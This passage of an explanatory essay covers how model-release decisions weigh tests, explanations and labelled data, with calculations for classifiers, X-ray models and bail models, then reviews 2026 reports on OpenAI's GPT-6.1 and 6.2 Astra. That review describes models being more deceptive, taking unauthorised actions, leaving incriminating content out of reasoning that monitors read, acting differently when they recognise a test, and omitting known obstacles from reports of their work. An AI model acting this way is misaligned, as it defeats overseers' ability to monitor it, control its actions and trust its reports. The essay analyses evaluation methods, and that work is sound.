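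Now suppose the hospital has a test that detects 90% of faulty models and clears 90% of sound ones. If the test finds nothing, the probability of a fault falls to about 2%, and the hospital can release the model. If it finds a fault, the probability rises to 65%, and the model should stay out of use until someone fixes it. The test is worth doing because its result determines the decision.

The same test might not be enough when the stakes are higher. If a faulty model would do 100 times as much harm as a sound one would do good, the highest acceptable chance that the model is faulty is about 1%. A clean test result still leaves a 2% chance, so the hospital would need a better test or a way to limit the harm, such as having a doctor check every answer.

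An odd explanation should therefore block release when the possible harm is severe and nobody can test the suspicion well enough. If tests confirm the suspicion, that should block release when the feature is likely to change in use and the resulting errors would be too serious. Relying on a feature is sometimes unacceptable even if the model generalises. This may be why the law students objected to a bail model's use of race, in which case better accuracy would not have resolved their objection.

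Blocking one model does not commit the hospital to deploying the other, because both may be worse than its current practice. A model with a familiar explanation should still go through the tests.

### What direct measurement would cost

When labelled data from the place of use are cheap, measuring the models is usually better than judging their explanations. In the newsgroup experiment, the better classifier was right on 69.0% of web pages and the other on 57.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% threshold, each classifier would need about

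$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.690 \times 0.310 + 0.573 \times 0.427)}{(0.690-0.573)^2} \approx 260$$

labelled pages.

This treats the two samples as independent, as if each classifier saw different pages. Testing both on the same pages requires less labelling. If they disagreed on 30% of pages, about 170 pages would be enough, and only the 50 or so on which they disagreed would need labels.

On the same assumption, someone who labelled just nine pages on which the classifiers disagreed, and picked the classifier that was right more often, would choose correctly about 90% of the time. With the best explanations, about 89% of participants chose correctly. Most people can quickly tell an atheist website from a Christian one, so labelling nine pages might take less time than studying the explanations.

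Explanations matter most when such labels are unavailable or the failure is rare. A court testing a bail model must wait to see what released defendants do, and it never learns what detained defendants would have done. For models A and B above, detecting the difference between severe error rates of 0.5% and 0.1% would take about 2,900 labelled cases per model. If a failure affects one case in 100,000, someone would have to check about 300,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

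An explanation can greatly reduce the number of labelled images this measurement needs by suggesting which cases to check. Suppose that all of A's and B's severe errors occur on tagged X-rays, which make up 1% of cases. The severe error rates on tagged X-rays are then 50% for A and 10% for B, and about 20 labelled images of this kind per model would be enough to detect the difference. But this works only if the explanations include a tagged X-ray and someone realises that the tag matters.

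### What developers' release decisions rest on

Developers of large language models can test them on thousands of tasks before release, and their published accounts from 2026 describe decisions based mainly on such tests. In September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model intended for long tasks with little supervision. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company's own testing suggested the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what it was authorised to do.

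The model had improved in other ways. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes progress on "model laziness", where a model puts in less effort when a task becomes difficult, and reports a trade-off between persistence and unauthorised action. People asked which version performed better could therefore have chosen the one that OpenAI held back. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the published accounts do not name the evaluations, so outsiders cannot tell how large the difference was.

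OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the version OpenAI released in September in detail with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In workplace tasks designed to invite mistakes, such as unauthorised purchases or leaks of private data, Astra caused unintended outcomes 3.0% of the time and Sol 8.0%, with both models following the default rules about asking for approval. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also bases its risk assessment partly on a comparison with a model the company had already released.

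These comparisons used reasoning text to look for signs of misbehaviour rather than to judge how convincing a model was. OpenAI simulated Astra's use on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and judged misbehaviour from the model's step-by-step reasoning. Astra received about 53% fewer flags than Sol for more serious misbehaviour. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is also less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so some of the fall in flags might reflect what Astra left out. Tests that record a model's actions, such as whether it made a purchase, are less affected by this problem.

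OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a similar concern about Anthropic's assessments. It adds that the evaluators came largely from the same model family as the model they assessed, so they may have agreed because they shared its assumptions.

Behavioural tests can also mislead, because a model may recognise a test and act differently. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reasoned about how they were being assessed respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Still, models that scored better on the test tended to do better in real use. Such tests may therefore be more reliable for ranking two models than for predicting how often either will misbehave, and a decision based on expected harm needs both the ranking and the frequency.

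Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after holding back GPT-6.1. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work to users, so the company evidently did not require the next version to match GPT-6 on every measure of such reporting.
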